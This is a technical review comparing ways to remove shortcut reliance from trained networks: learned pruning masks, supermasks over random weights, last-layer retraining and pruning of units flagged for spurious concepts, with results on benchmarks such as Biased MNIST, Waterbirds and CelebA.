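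Idrissi and colleagues saw a similar decline when they trained whole networks with group weights. Worst-group accuracy rose early and then fell, and their best run on CivilComments stopped after three passes over the training data. They also tested seven methods on four benchmarks without group labels in the validation set, selecting models by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy. This lowered worst-group accuracy by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. They conclude that group labels matter more for choosing a model than for training it.

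*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) raises the same objection to methods that find rare examples by stopping training early. Users choose the stopping point with group-labelled validation data, which brings back the supervision those methods were meant to avoid. This choice can still be poor if the validation set contains few rare examples, as *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) found for another correction method.

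The published comparisons on CivilComments are also weak evidence. De Moura Matos and colleagues compare BISE's 80.4% with 72.0% for ordinary training with group weights, a figure from Idrissi and colleagues. Group-weighted training would be a good control for the mask if the two experiments were alike. But the table takes its 80.4% for Group DRO from a different paper, and Idrissi and colleagues got only 69.9% with that method. Since results for the same method can differ by ten points between papers, BISE's eight-point lead may not come from the mask. Training a network with group weights in BISE's own setup would show whether it does.

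### What the weights and the penalty contribute

An ablation on Biased MNIST at a 99% correlation separates the group weights from the information penalty. None of these networks had any fine-tuning.

| Group weights | Information penalty | Unbiased accuracy | Weights removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 91.9 | 5.8% |
| yes | no | 96.0 | 18.5% |
| no | yes | 91.1 | 18.7% |
| yes | yes | 96.1 | 20.9% |

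The group weights provide nearly all the accuracy. According to De Moura Matos and colleagues, the penalty mainly removes more of the network's weights. This effect is clear when the penalty is used alone, but with the group weights it adds only 2.4 points of sparsity, less than the variation between seeds.

The penalty may do so little because of how BISE computes it. If the search uses batches of 100 images, as the original training did, about 74% of batches contain at most one bias-conflicting image at this correlation. Mutual information calculated from a single image is always zero, so the penalty would be inactive in most batches.

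The first row is surprising because a mask trained on biased data with the ordinary loss still gains three points over the full network's 88.9%. MRM gained nothing in similar conditions. The validation set may explain the gain, since it lets the experimenter pick whichever mask happens to rely least on colour.

The mask improves accuracy without removing colour information from the network. De Moura Matos and colleagues attached new heads to the full network and to the finished subnetwork, then trained the heads to identify the colour using balanced images. The head on the full network was 97.6% accurate and the one on the subnetwork 82.1%, where chance is 10%. FFW's results lacked this stricter test. The subnetwork classifies 96% of the digits correctly while its last hidden layer still carries most of the information about colour. The mask therefore seems to work mainly by changing which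 information reaches the classifier in usable form.

### Learned, random and magnitude pruning

De Moura Matos and colleagues tested on Biased MNIST whether removing almost any fifth of the network would weaken the shortcut. They removed filters, without fine-tuning, in three orders: at random, by the size of their weights with the smallest first, and by the trained value m with the lowest first.

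Removing filters at random lowered accuracy quickly. Removing them by size lowered it more slowly but never raised it above the full network's level. Removing them by m raised accuracy above that level over a range of sparsities, peaking near BISE's own cutoff. Past the peak, accuracy fell towards chance because the filters being removed were ones the search had learned to keep.

The experiment shows that the choice of filters matters, which the comparison of DCWP with GraSP could not show. It doesn't show that training a mask is the best way to choose them, because random and size-based pruning use no bias labels, whereas BISE uses one for every image. A stronger baseline would be a simple score that also uses bias labels, such as how much the group-weighted loss changes when each filter is switched off alone. With only 240 filters, this score would take little compute.

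Part of the damage from pruning is easy to repair. Batch normalisation layers rescale each filter's output using an average and a spread recorded during training, which become outdated when pruning removes earlier filters. Updating them during the search raised accuracy on Biased MNIST from 96.1% to 97.3% at a 99% correlation and from 90.8% to 94.0% at 99.7%, removing about a third of the remaining errors. De Moura Matos and colleagues leave these updates out of the standard method to keep the number of trained values small. Also training the layers' scales and offsets gave a smaller gain or none.

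### Guessed and noisy bias labels

BISE can also work with guessed bias labels. De Moura Matos and colleagues train a second network for one pass through the data, much as in *Just Train Twice*, and use its prediction for each image as the bias label.

On Biased MNIST, the guesses closely match the true colours, and accuracy stays within half a point of the version with real labels. On CelebA, accuracy is 87.5%, compared with 89.7% with real labels and 76.5% for the full network. The last mask, which needs no validation set, reaches 85.1%. These CelebA figures are averages over the "three best seeds", so a typical run would probably do worse.

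Guesses of this kind can't balance CelebA properly. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) reports that even a small network trained to find the best possible weights from only a standard network's predictions and the class label could not give the four groups equal weight. BISE's result suggests that a rough correction can still improve a mask considerably.

Random errors in the labels do more damage. De Moura Matos and colleagues replaced a share of the colour labels on Biased MNIST with random ones and found that the mask still beat the full network at every noise level, though sometimes only slightly. Such noise is harmful because counterexamples are rare. If 10% of the labels are wrong, about 5,900 aligned digits look like counterexamples, ten times as many as the real ones.

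### Savings in computation

On CelebA, the mask removes 67.6% of the weights and cuts the operations needed for one image by 55%, from 1,819 million to 822 million. The reduction in operations is 39% on Corrupted CIFAR-10 at a 95% correlation, 21% to 35% on Biased MNIST at correlations up to 99.7%, and 17% on Multi-Color MNIST. De Moura Matos and colleagues count operations but don't measure running times, so the actual speed-up may be smaller.

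The search takes more training than "without retraining" might suggest. With the standard settings, the temperature must be halved ten times to drop below 0.001, so the gates train for 100 passes through the data. The auxiliary head trains alone for another 50 passes at the start and 50 after each halving, for a total of 550. By comparison, the original Biased MNIST network trained for 80 passes at a 99% correlation.

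Most of this training is probably unnecessary. Halving the temperature after every pass, which shortens gate training to ten passes, gave 95.9% instead of 96.1%. Training the head for one pass at a time instead of 50 also gave 95.9%. De Moura Matos and colleagues did not test the two changes together, but if they work in combination, the whole search would take about 21 passes.

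## Does a successful mask show that the network already held the solution?

BISE and FFW masks don't change any weights, so if the remaining subnetwork ignores the shortcut, it seems natural to conclude that the trained network already contained the solution. Le and colleagues draw this conclusion from PruSC, even though PruSC also fine-tunes the weights. The functional lottery ticket hypothesis is a general version of this claim.

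In a trivial sense, the network always held the solution, because a network with n weights has 2^n possible masks and any subnetwork a search returns is one of them. The more interesting claim is that ordinary training put the solution there. But a mask search adjusts thousands or millions of scores to reduce a loss on labelled examples, much as ordinary training adjusts weights, so the search itself might be learning the solution by selecting among the frozen weights. Experiments on untrained networks show how much a search can learn this way.

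### Masks over random weights

Zhou, Lan and colleagues (*Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, 2019) asked why it helps to set pruned weights to zero. When they instead froze the pruned weights at their random starting values, accuracy fell. Accuracy improved when they set to zero every weight that had moved towards zero during training, whether or not the mask had pruned it. Pruning a shrinking weight moves it further in the direction it was already going, so they concluded that masking is a form of training.

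Zhou and colleagues then applied masks to untrained networks. Keeping only the weights that would have become large during training, at their random starting values, raised accuracy on MNIST from 10% to nearly 40%. Also requiring that these weights would have kept the same sign raised accuracy to about 80%. They named such masks supermasks. Choosing these early masks still required information from a trained network, so they next trained masks directly, learning the probability of keeping each weight while the random weights stayed frozen.

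| Network and data | Learned mask, random weights | Learned mask, random signs only, rescaled | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 95.3 | 98.0 | 97.7 |
| 2 convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 64.4 | 66.0 | 69.2 |
| 4 convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 65.4 | 72.5 | 75.4 |
| 6 convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 65.3 | 76.5 | 78.3 |

In the "random signs only" column, all the weights in a layer have the same size and differ only in a random sign. The search scales up the remaining weights to make up for the pruned ones. These weights contain no information about digits or objects, so all of it comes from the mask. On MNIST, the masked network does as well as one trained in the ordinary way.

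Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, extended this to ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. Their algorithm, edge-popup, gives every weight a score and uses only the highest-scoring share of weights in each layer. The straight-through estimator then updates all the scores, including those of weights that are currently off:

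new score = old score − learning rate × w × (slope of the loss with respect to the effective weight)

A Wide ResNet-50 with random weights, of which the mask kept 30%, reached 73.3% accuracy, the same as a trained ResNet-34 of about the same size. A fully trained Wide ResNet-50 reaches 78.1%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was best when the mask kept between 30% and 70% of the weights, the range with the most possible masks. Widening the network while keeping the same number of weights also improved accuracy. Both patterns suggest that the search succeeds because it has many possible masks to choose from.

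Liu and colleagues ran almost the same search on a BERT that had not been trained on the task, since movement pruning with frozen weights uses the same update. *Slot Machines* (2021) chooses between two fixed random values for each connection, rather than turning it on or off, and reaches 97.0% on MNIST.

### Why random networks contain good subnetworks

Ramanujan and colleagues argue informally that if each of a network's S subnetworks has a tiny chance q of performing well, the chance that none does is (1 − q)^S, which approaches zero as the network grows. Subnetworks share weights, so their chances aren't independent, but the conclusion still holds.

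Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020) prove the strong lottery ticket hypothesis in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. For any target network of depth l with suitably bounded weights, a sufficiently wide random network of depth 2l contains, with high probability, a subnetwork whose output stays within ε of the target's on every input of bounded size. The required width grows only polynomially with the size of the target and with 1/ε.

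The proof builds the target one weight at a time. Suppose the target multiplies a positive input by 0.3. In the random network, the input passes through hidden units, each with an incoming and an outgoing weight drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. A unit works if both weights are positive and their product is within 0.01 of 0.3. About one unit in 166 meets this condition, so 1,000 units have a 99.8% chance of including at least one. The mask keeps that unit's connection to the input and drops the alternatives. A second unit handles negative inputs in the same way.

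The theorem guarantees that a good mask exists, but not that a search will find it. Malach and colleagues show that, under standard hardness assumptions, no efficient algorithm can always find the best one. Fischer, Gadhikar and Burkholz (2021), in *Lottery Tickets with Nonzero Biases*, identify another limit, which arises because random networks usually start with every bias term (the constant added to a unit's input) at zero. Such a network outputs zero when its input is zero, whatever the mask, so it can't approximate a constant output of 0.5. They remove this limit by extending the proof to random networks with nonzero biases. Trained networks normally have nonzero biases too, so the zero-bias limit doesn't support the inference that a network already held the solution a mask reveals.

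### How much a mask can store

A mask with n switches holds at most n bits. The weight mask for the Biased MNIST network in BISE's experiments would have 531,210 bits, or about 66 kilobytes. Specifying one of ten digits takes 3.3 bits, so the labels of all 60,000 training images need about 199,000 bits, less than half of what the weight mask can hold. BISE's mask over units has only 240 bits, or 30 bytes, enough for the labels of 72 images. Yet at a 99.7% correlation, it raised unbiased accuracy from 66.1% to 90.8%. Thirty bytes seems too little to describe most of a digit classifier from scratch, so the frozen weights probably already held most of the solution.

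Theoretical results also support treating unit masks as better evidence than weight masks. Malach and colleagues prove that in a random network with one hidden layer, removing whole units is about as powerful as training only the last layer. Neither method can efficiently imitate even a single ordinary unit with arbitrary weights, but weight masks can.

But a unit mask with enough switches can still learn. In *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024) trained a mask over 10,000 random hidden units, using a sigmoid that grew steeper during training, much like FFW's gates. The masked network reached 91.9% on MNIST with about 4,527 units left on. They also prove that switching units off is enough to approximate any continuous function if the hidden layer is wide enough, although the widths in the proof are enormous. BISE's evidence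 is therefore weaker for BERT, where the mask has 46,848 switches, several times as many as Williams and colleagues used, than for ResNet-18, where the masks have 3,840.

When repeated searches return similar masks, this may show only that some of the available weights suit the task better than others. Csordás and colleagues found that repeated searches on one trained network return nearly the same mask, which suggests that the search finds something definite in the network. But when Williams and colleagues repeated their search on the same random weights, the two masks also agreed on most units.

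### What failed searches show

Nahon and colleagues' FFW masks failed on networks that had barely begun training, so their success on trained networks can't come from the mask search alone.

The result depends on the search. FFW leaves the last layer unmasked and penalises colour information, while Zhou and colleagues needed learning rates of 20 to 100, far above normal, to train masks on random weights. A search tuned for random weights might have found a digit classifier in the barely trained network where FFW failed. Success reveals less about the original network when the search is more powerful, so FFW's failures early in training make its later successes more informative.

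Pagliardini and colleagues found that their MRM masks scored at chance when the shortcut predicted every training label. They took this to mean that the network had ignored the harder feature, but later work on the same kind of images suggests otherwise.

### Evidence from changing the image

In one experiment in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks on versions of Waterbirds, then tested them on birds against plain grey without changing the weights or the mask. This avoided the question of whether the solution was found or learned. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

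| Training images | Birds on land or water | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| Background unrelated to bird | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

When the background is removed, the biased networks classify the birds almost as well as a network trained only on images with grey backgrounds. The biased networks were not trained further between the two tests, so they must already have had this ability. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's output for a whole image is close to the sum of its outputs for the bird and the background separately. If so, removing the background's contribution would leave a good bird classifier. It is still unclear whether any mask can do this without damaging the bird's contribution.

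All of these networks started from weights trained on ImageNet, which may be where the bird features came from. That possibility affects claims about biased training, but not whether the features existed before the mask search.

The grey-background test is less reliable for other images. Kirichenko and colleagues also used dominoes like those of Pagliardini and colleagues, with a 0 or a 1 in the upper half as the shortcut. Blanking out the upper half may not make it neutral, because a 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0 and so looks more like a blank. They therefore tested directly what the last hidden layer contained.

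### Retraining only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), Kirichenko and colleagues' method, is one of the baselines for PruSC. It trains a new last layer on a small group-balanced set, and with two classes this training is logistic regression.

On dominoes with a perfect shortcut, the original network got 0% in the worst group. A new last layer reached high worst-group accuracy when the lower half showed digits (7 or 9) or clothing (coat or dress), but not when it showed vehicles (car or truck). With a 95% or 99% correlation, the new layer came close to the best achievable accuracy on all three datasets. These networks had no ImageNet training. Because a linear layer can also learn something from random features, Kirichenko and colleagues ran an additional baseline and confirmed that the networks had learned a non-trivial representation of the lower half.

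So the network in Pagliardini and colleagues' experiment may well have encoded the lower digit. Because the mask search used only biased images, its failure doesn't show that the feature was missing or that masks can't supply missing features.

DFR also works on photographs and came within two points of PruSC on CelebA in Le and colleagues' comparison. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) calls last-layer retraining the state of the art and gives the same explanation for why it works, which is that standard training already learns sufficient features for every group.

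More recent work has narrowed the claim. LaBonte and colleagues had reported that retraining the last layer helped even when the held-out data was as unbalanced as the training set. Hill and colleagues first suspected neural collapse was the reason, but their experiments didn't support this. They found that retraining gave no improvement over standard training when the held-out set had the same group balance as the training set, helped greatly when the balance was better, and hurt when it was worse.

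Methods that seem to work without group labels turned out to balance the groups indirectly. Automatic feature reweighting, for example, multiplies an image's weight by exp(−γp), where p is the original network's probability for the correct label. Images that break the shortcut tend to have a low p, so they get more weight. With γ = 4, an image with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.9.

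The new layer can also pick up the shortcut again, since the shortcut features are still there. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) proposes to reduce this by whitening, which transforms the features to be uncorrelated and have equal variance. Last-layer retraining therefore shows that the right features are present, but the information about which ones they are comes from the balanced data rather than the network, as it does in FFW.

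### Features without a working subnetwork

A network can contain the right features without containing a subnetwork that uses them correctly. Suppose a network's output is 0.5 × shape + 2 × colour, where a positive output means one class and each feature is positive for that class in training. Removing the colour weight leaves a correct classifier. But if training had given shape a weight of −0.1, perhaps to offset too strong a response to colour, removing the colour weight would leave a classifier that is always wrong. Retraining the last layer could make the shape weight positive, but a mask can only keep or remove it.

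Real networks have many features and several layers, so a mask might work in another way. Even so, success with DFR doesn't imply that a mask will succeed. On CelebA, for example, PruSC's mask without fine-tuning did worse than the full network, although a new last layer did much better. The Waterbirds results are more favourable to masks because the existing last layer already used the bird features correctly when the background was grey.

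### Does removing weights help by itself?

Some of the improvement might come simply from making the network smaller, since a smaller network has less room to memorise exceptions. *REST*, by Zhao and colleagues, tests a related idea by training sparse networks from scratch, with between 0.05% and 5% of the usual number of weights. Training starts with a random set of connections. Every 1,000 iterations, it removes those with the smallest weights and adds the same number of new connections elsewhere. Images that break the shortcut count 10 to 80 times as much as the rest.

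The comparison below includes RigL, an existing sparse training method that seems to use the ordinary loss here. The figures show unbiased accuracy, except for BFFHQ, where they show accuracy on bias-conflicting faces.

| Dataset | Counterexamples | Dense, ordinary loss | RigL | REST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST | 0.5% | 45.7 | 36.3 | 48.3 |
| Coloured MNIST | 1% | 69.6 | 60.1 | 72.1 |
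| Coloured MNIST | 2% | 83.3 | 74.7 | 84.8 |
| Coloured MNIST | 5% | 93.2 | 89.5 | 93.7 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.5% | 25.9 | 23.5 | 26.7 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 1% | 27.4 | 26.0 | 28.8 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 2% | 31.0 | 30.9 | 33.1 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 5% | 37.0 | 37.4 | 39.4 |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 41.8 | 50.0 | 63.5 |

Sparsity alone lowered accuracy by 4 to 10 points on coloured digits and made little difference on most of the damaged photographs. It seems to have helped on BFFHQ, but guessing would also score 50% there. RigL's network had only about 5,600 weights left, so it may have lost the shortcut along with nearly everything else.

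REST beats the dense network in every row, but its advantage could come from the extra weight on counterexamples. Settling this requires a comparison with a dense network trained with the same reweighting. Zhao and colleagues mention such a baseline but leave it out of the table. Their introduction also reports gains of 28.3, 9.9 and 23.7 points at 0.5% counterexamples, whereas the table implies 2.6, 0.8 and 21.7.

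Ordinary pruning of trained networks doesn't reliably help rare groups either. It hardly changed unbiased accuracy on Biased MNIST, and it hurt rare groups in Bhaskar and colleagues' BERT subnetworks and in the CelebA mask that Le and colleagues trained without their contrastive loss.

This is likely because pruning methods usually aim to preserve average performance, which hardly depends on weights that matter only for a rare group. A debiasing mask's benefit must therefore come from which weights it removes, and that depends on the loss and the data.

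### Two controls

A useful control would be to run the same mask search on random weights, with the same architecture, switches, loss and images. If the search did nearly as well on random weights as on the trained network, we could infer little from its success about what training had produced. The search settings should be tuned separately for the random network because supermasks need unusual learning rates. Nahon and colleagues' searches on barely trained networks come close to this control, but they cover one benchmark and one set of search settings. Le and colleagues' main experiments don't include a search on random weights.

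The other control is to train a new last layer, instead of a mask, on the same data. If the new layer does as well as the mask, the data and the existing features are enough to explain the result. Le and colleagues ran this control with PruSC's cluster subset. The new last layer did far better than the mask alone, though not as well as the mask with fine-tuning. The FFW paper doesn't include this comparison, although its balanced images are what DFR needs.

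Neither control would take long. A search on random weights takes about as long as the original search, and Kirichenko and colleagues retrain the last layer of large ImageNet networks in minutes.

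## How much group information the searches need, compared with pruning flagged units

The data used in a mask search affect what its success proves and determine who can use the method. Someone who discovers a shortcut in a trained network usually has the training images and their class labels, but may have no balanced set and no record of which images contain the shortcut. Pruning flagged units, which removes the units that respond to the shortcut, instead requires a name for the shortcut and some images that show it.

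### What each search uses

The table separates the information used to train a mask from the information researchers use to choose a mask or tune its settings. Claims that a method is "annotation-free" often apply only to training. The last column gives the number of bias-conflicting examples in one experiment for each method.

| Search | Used to train the mask | Used to choose the mask or its settings | Bias-conflicting examples |
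|---|---|---|---|
| FFW | separate balanced set with a bias label on every image | balanced validation set; penalty strength chosen from task and bias accuracy on Biased MNIST | about 32,400 of 36,000 digits |
| BISE | bias label on every training image | unbiased validation set on three of five datasets | 600 of 60,000 digits |
| BISE, guessed labels | predictions of a briefly trained network | unbiased validation set | 1,387 blond men among 162,770 faces |
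| DCWP | errors of a deliberately biased network | unbiased accuracy on BFFHQ; loss weights that depend on the share of counterexamples | 96 of 19,200 portraits |
| BERT masks, Meissner and colleagues | confidence of a weak model | a weak model that suits the shortcut | not counted |
| BERT masks, Liu and colleagues | a classifier built on a known cue, such as word overlap | ordinary test data, after challenge-set results had ruled out early checkpoints | not counted |
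| PruSC | clusters of the network's own representations | no group labels, according to Le and colleagues | 2,660 of 74,560 faces |

The original demonstration of MRM, like FFW, used group information. According to Le and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues trained the mask on digits balanced by colour. Later tests of MRM used only class labels.

### Labels that enter through model selection

DCWP trains without bias labels, but for BFFHQ, Park and colleagues report the model with the best unbiased accuracy, apparently measured on the test images. Anyone repeating this on new data would need a balanced set of portraits to choose the model, and could use that same set to train the mask.

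PruSC has the strongest claim to need no group annotation. Le and colleagues use eight clusters in every experiment, and their sensitivity tests on CelebA show low and unstable worst-group accuracy with fewer than eight. This doesn't mean they used group labels to choose the number. But a user without group labels couldn't repeat the test on a new dataset, and would have to rely on indirect signs such as how well each cluster matches a single class.

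Four other methods in Le and colleagues' comparison use group labels only for validation, and none of them trains a mask. Their published worst-group accuracies range from 83.9% to 90.3% on CelebA, where PruSC reaches 89.7%. On Waterbirds, which has a balanced validation set, they range from 89.8% to 93.0%, well above PruSC. One of the four comes from LaBonte and colleagues. Le and colleagues point out that the paper's result tables list this method as annotation-free, but its limitations section mentions a small validation set with group labels for model selection.

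The same issue affects methods that edit a network without searching for a mask. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) weakens a known spurious feature by changing one weight, and a setting r controls the strength of the change. On MetaShift, another image benchmark, an r of 0.0199 brought worst-group accuracy to within 0.1 points of the average. In the paper, a change counts as too strong if average accuracy collapses or a different group becomes the worst. Checking for a new worst group requires group labels.

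Even with group labels, choosing a mask using a small validation set is noisy. The Waterbirds validation set has 133 waterbirds on land. If a mask's true accuracy on this group is 80%, its measured accuracy has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The best of ten such masks would score about 85% by luck if their errors were unrelated. Successive masks from one search share many errors, so the effect would be smaller, but it could still exceed the differences between some published methods.

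### Counting examples as well as labels

Labels help with debiasing mainly because they identify the rare examples that break the shortcut. At a 99% correlation, 600 of 60,000 digits break it, so someone labelling the whole set would find one for every 100 labels. In a set with random colours, nine in ten digits break the shortcut.

Class labels can reduce the number of group labels needed to find counterexamples. Only one Waterbirds training image in 86 shows a waterbird on land, but labelling the backgrounds of the waterbirds alone would find one for every 20 labels. This doesn't help on Biased MNIST, where counterexamples are equally rare in every class.

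Mining can reduce the number of labels needed to find counterexamples. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% counterexamples, Park and colleagues' cruder miner picks 1,780 images, about one in five of which is a real counterexample. A person who checked only those picks would label about five images per counterexample found, instead of about 100, and would find about 80% of all the counterexamples. Park and colleagues use the picks unchecked, but a few hours of checking might be a good compromise between full annotation and none.

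Guessed group labels can reduce accuracy on some groups when nobody checks them. When Le and colleagues replaced PruSC's clusters on CelebA with groups guessed from errors, accuracy on blond men rose from 50.2% to 64.9%, but accuracy on non-blond women fell from 78.5% to 68.7%. With true gender labels, accuracy was 87.7% on blond men and 84.8% on non-blond women.

Labelling cannot add counterexamples that the data lack. Even with complete bias labels, Biased MNIST at a 99.9% correlation has only about six counterexamples per digit, and the ISIC skin-lesion data have no malignant lesions with a patch beside them. Flagged pruning is attractive mainly because it can learn what a patch looks like from other images, which is an advantage in such cases.

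### How to flag a unit

Pruning flagged units means scoring every unit by how well its activity matches a concept such as water, then removing the units with the highest scores. *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks* (2019) describes one way to compute the scores, called network dissection. This method uses Broden, a collection of images with labels showing which pixels belong to which concept.

For each image, the technique records where a convolutional unit is active and enlarges this map to the size of the image. It then marks the pixels where the activation is high for that unit. The score is the number of pixels that are both marked and labelled with a given concept, divided by the number that are marked, labelled or both. A unit counts as a detector of that concept if the score exceeds 0.05.

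Suppose water covers 200 of every 10,000 pixels in the collection, and a unit is highly active on 50. If all 50 show water, the score is 50/200 = 0.25. If only 15 do, the score is 15/235 = 0.064, which still passes the threshold. In that case, 70% of the pixels on which the unit is highly active show something other than water, and removing the unit could damage the network's ability to recognise birds. The threshold suits a study of which concepts a network represents, but it is low for deciding which units to delete.

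An image-text model such as CLIP, which places pictures and phrases in a common space, can replace the pixel labels. It rates how well each image matches a phrase such as "a photo of water", and the unit's score is the correlation between these ratings and its activations. However, the ratings can't separate water from things that usually appear with it, such as boats and seabirds.

Either kind of score can use images from a different source, and neither needs class labels or bias-conflicting examples. The user still has to know the concept and decide how many units to remove. Choosing that number by worst-group accuracy requires group labels.

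### A worked case on Waterbirds

Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, removed flagged neurons and measured worst-group accuracy. They used an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50, which outputs 2,048 numbers per image, and trained only a linear classifier on Waterbirds. The classifier learned the shortcut from the biased training images, which the network had never been trained on.

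An existing segmentation model outlined the bird in each training image. Darbinyan and colleagues then used integrated gradients to estimate how much each pixel influences a neuron. A neuron's score is the average size of that influence, regardless of sign, over bird pixels minus the average over background pixels. For example, a neuron that averages 0.02 on the bird and 0.05 on the background scores −0.03. Averaging per pixel keeps the background from dominating the score just because it has more pixels.

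They kept only the neurons with the highest scores and trained a new linear classifier on the same biased images. The table compares this with other ways of preparing the features.

| Features for the linear classifier | Group labels in training | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| all 2,048 neurons | no | 83.1 | 60.2 |
| 100 neurons that depend most on the bird | no | 88.0 | 67.7 |
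| 300 features, chosen in the same way after a random rotation | no | 81.4 | 55.8 |
| label part of a group-aware autoencoder | yes | 91.2 | 78.7 |
| 20 features of that part that depend most on the bird | yes | 93.5 | 81.0 |
| all neurons, classifier trained on balanced images | balanced set | 92.3 | 82.9 |

Removing the flagged neurons raised worst-group accuracy by 7.5 points without any background labels in training. The gain persisted with up to 260 neurons removed, so the exact number isn't critical. However, Darbinyan and colleagues plot worst-group accuracy for many numbers of neurons, which requires group labels. Someone without those labels would have to choose a number without knowing how it affects worst-group accuracy.

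The rotation tests whether the gain depends on individual neurons. It replaces each neuron with a random mixture of all of them, which preserves the information but spreads it out. After the rotation, choosing features in the same way no longer helped, so some of the original neurons must specialise in the bird or the background. A second network, RegNetY, gave similar results. With DINOv2, which was trained on unlabelled images, keeping the top neurons made the classifier worse. Its neurons differed less in their scores, and Darbinyan and colleagues conclude that most of them probably mix information about the bird and the background.

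### Flags in CLIP and other networks

More recent work flags attention heads instead of neurons. *Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) studies CLIP, which classifies an image by finding the closest class description. CLIP's original training data makes it rely on backgrounds in Waterbirds even before any training on the benchmark. CLIP's image representation is a sum of contributions from separate parts of the network, so Yeo and colleagues can calculate how much each head shifts the result towards one class or another.

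Locate-Then-Correct looks only at bias-conflicting images. It compares the attention heads that contribute most when CLIP misclassifies such an image with those that contribute most when CLIP is right. It flags the heads that matter more in the mistakes as spurious and replaces each one's output with its average over the dataset. It also strengthens the heads that matter more in the correct answers, using GPT-4o's list of visual differences between the classes.

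Yeo and colleagues report a gain of more than 50% in worst-group accuracy over other methods that don't train the network. That figure covers both removing the spurious heads and strengthening the useful ones, so it doesn't measure pruning alone. The method also has to identify the images that break the shortcut, using either true group labels or CLIP's own predictions, so it needs much the same group information as the two versions of BISE.

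An earlier approach describes each head with a set of phrases and leaves a person to decide which heads are spurious. It needs no group labels, but Yeo and colleagues consider it laborious and often inconclusive. With their own method, they reuse the heads it flagged on Waterbirds for CounterAnimal, a benchmark of animals in unusual settings, without searching again. For gender bias, they choose heads using 25 occupations and test on 152 others.

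Another response to mixed units is to split them up. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, train a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of many more features than the layer has neurons. In a sample of a quarter of the neurons and features in one late layer, changing single features could steer CLIP towards about 550 concepts in a vocabulary of 5,000, compared with about 50 for single neurons.

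Joseph and colleagues improved accuracy on both Waterbirds and CelebA by suppressing chosen features, with the best results in the middle layers. On CelebA they reversed the usual task, suppressing blondness to improve gender classification, so their CelebA results can't be compared with those of the mask searches.

### When a flagged unit has no effect

A unit can respond strongly to a concept without affecting the network's answer. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) labels the neurons of a ResNet-50 trained on EuroSAT, satellite images of ten kinds of land. In one late layer, 41.65% of the neurons were labeled "fishing". Removing them all left accuracy unchanged in every class, which suggests that they were inactive or that the later layers ignored them.

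Neurons labelled "pink" or "purple" made up another 29.74%, and removing them had a much greater effect. The paper treats these colours as spurious because they seem unrelated to land use. But removing nearly a third of a layer could lower accuracy even if the network used no shortcut, and colour may be a legitimate clue in a satellite image. Worst-group accuracy on images where the supposed correlation doesn't hold would be a better test.

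*Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports a similar result for chest X-rays. In 62% of the clinical images, one attention head placed 34.6% of its attention on patches containing annotations. When the researchers digitally painted over the annotations in 200 images, the head's attention to the corners fell in 158 of them. This is good evidence that the head detects annotations.

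Switching the head off nevertheless changed the classifier's confidence by only about 0.01 on average, with no significant difference between images with and without annotations. A second classifier, trained on other data, gave the same null result. The paper's explanation is that transformers spread information across several heads, so the others can make up for the loss of one. Or the annotations may have had little influence on the diagnosis in the first place. The paper's explanation would be more convincing if painting over the annotations changed the diagnosis while switching the head off did not.

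A learned mask avoids part of this problem because its loss depends on the network's output. It can also switch off several heads together when no single head matters on its own, whereas flagged pruning usually scores one unit at a time.

### No direct comparison on the same network

No study found for this report both prunes flagged units and trains a mask on the same network. De Moura Matos and colleagues compare BISE only with random and magnitude pruning. Scores from different papers can't show which approach is better, because Darbinyan and colleagues used a network that had never trained on Waterbirds, and Yeo and colleagues used CLIP.

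The nearest substitute is the group-aware autoencoder in Darbinyan and colleagues' table. This linear transformation is trained with group labels and divides the representation into parts for the label, the background and everything else. On the same ResNet-50 features, keeping the label part gave a worst-group accuracy of 78.7%, 11 points higher than pruning flagged units. But a linear transformation, unlike a mask, can separate information that is mixed within individual neurons. The comparison therefore shows that group labels help, but not how much they would improve a mask.

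Combining the two kinds of information also worked well. Scoring the autoencoder's features by how much they depended on the bird, and keeping the top 20, raised worst-group accuracy by another 2.3 points, bringing it close to the 82.9% of a classifier trained on balanced images.

A direct test would take little compute on Biased MNIST, where BISE has only 240 filters to choose from. One arm could use plain coloured squares as the probe set and remove the filters that best distinguish the colours, while the other would use BISE's mask. Both arms should remove the same number of filters and use the same validation images, since otherwise the comparison might measure only how well each arm's model was selected.

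### Unknown and multiple shortcuts

Flagged pruning, FFW and the main form of BISE require someone to name the shortcut, so DCWP and PruSC, which don't, are better suited to shortcuts that nobody has noticed. Darbinyan and colleagues' scores would detect any shortcut in the background, even an unnamed one, but would miss one on the object itself, such as the colour of a digit.

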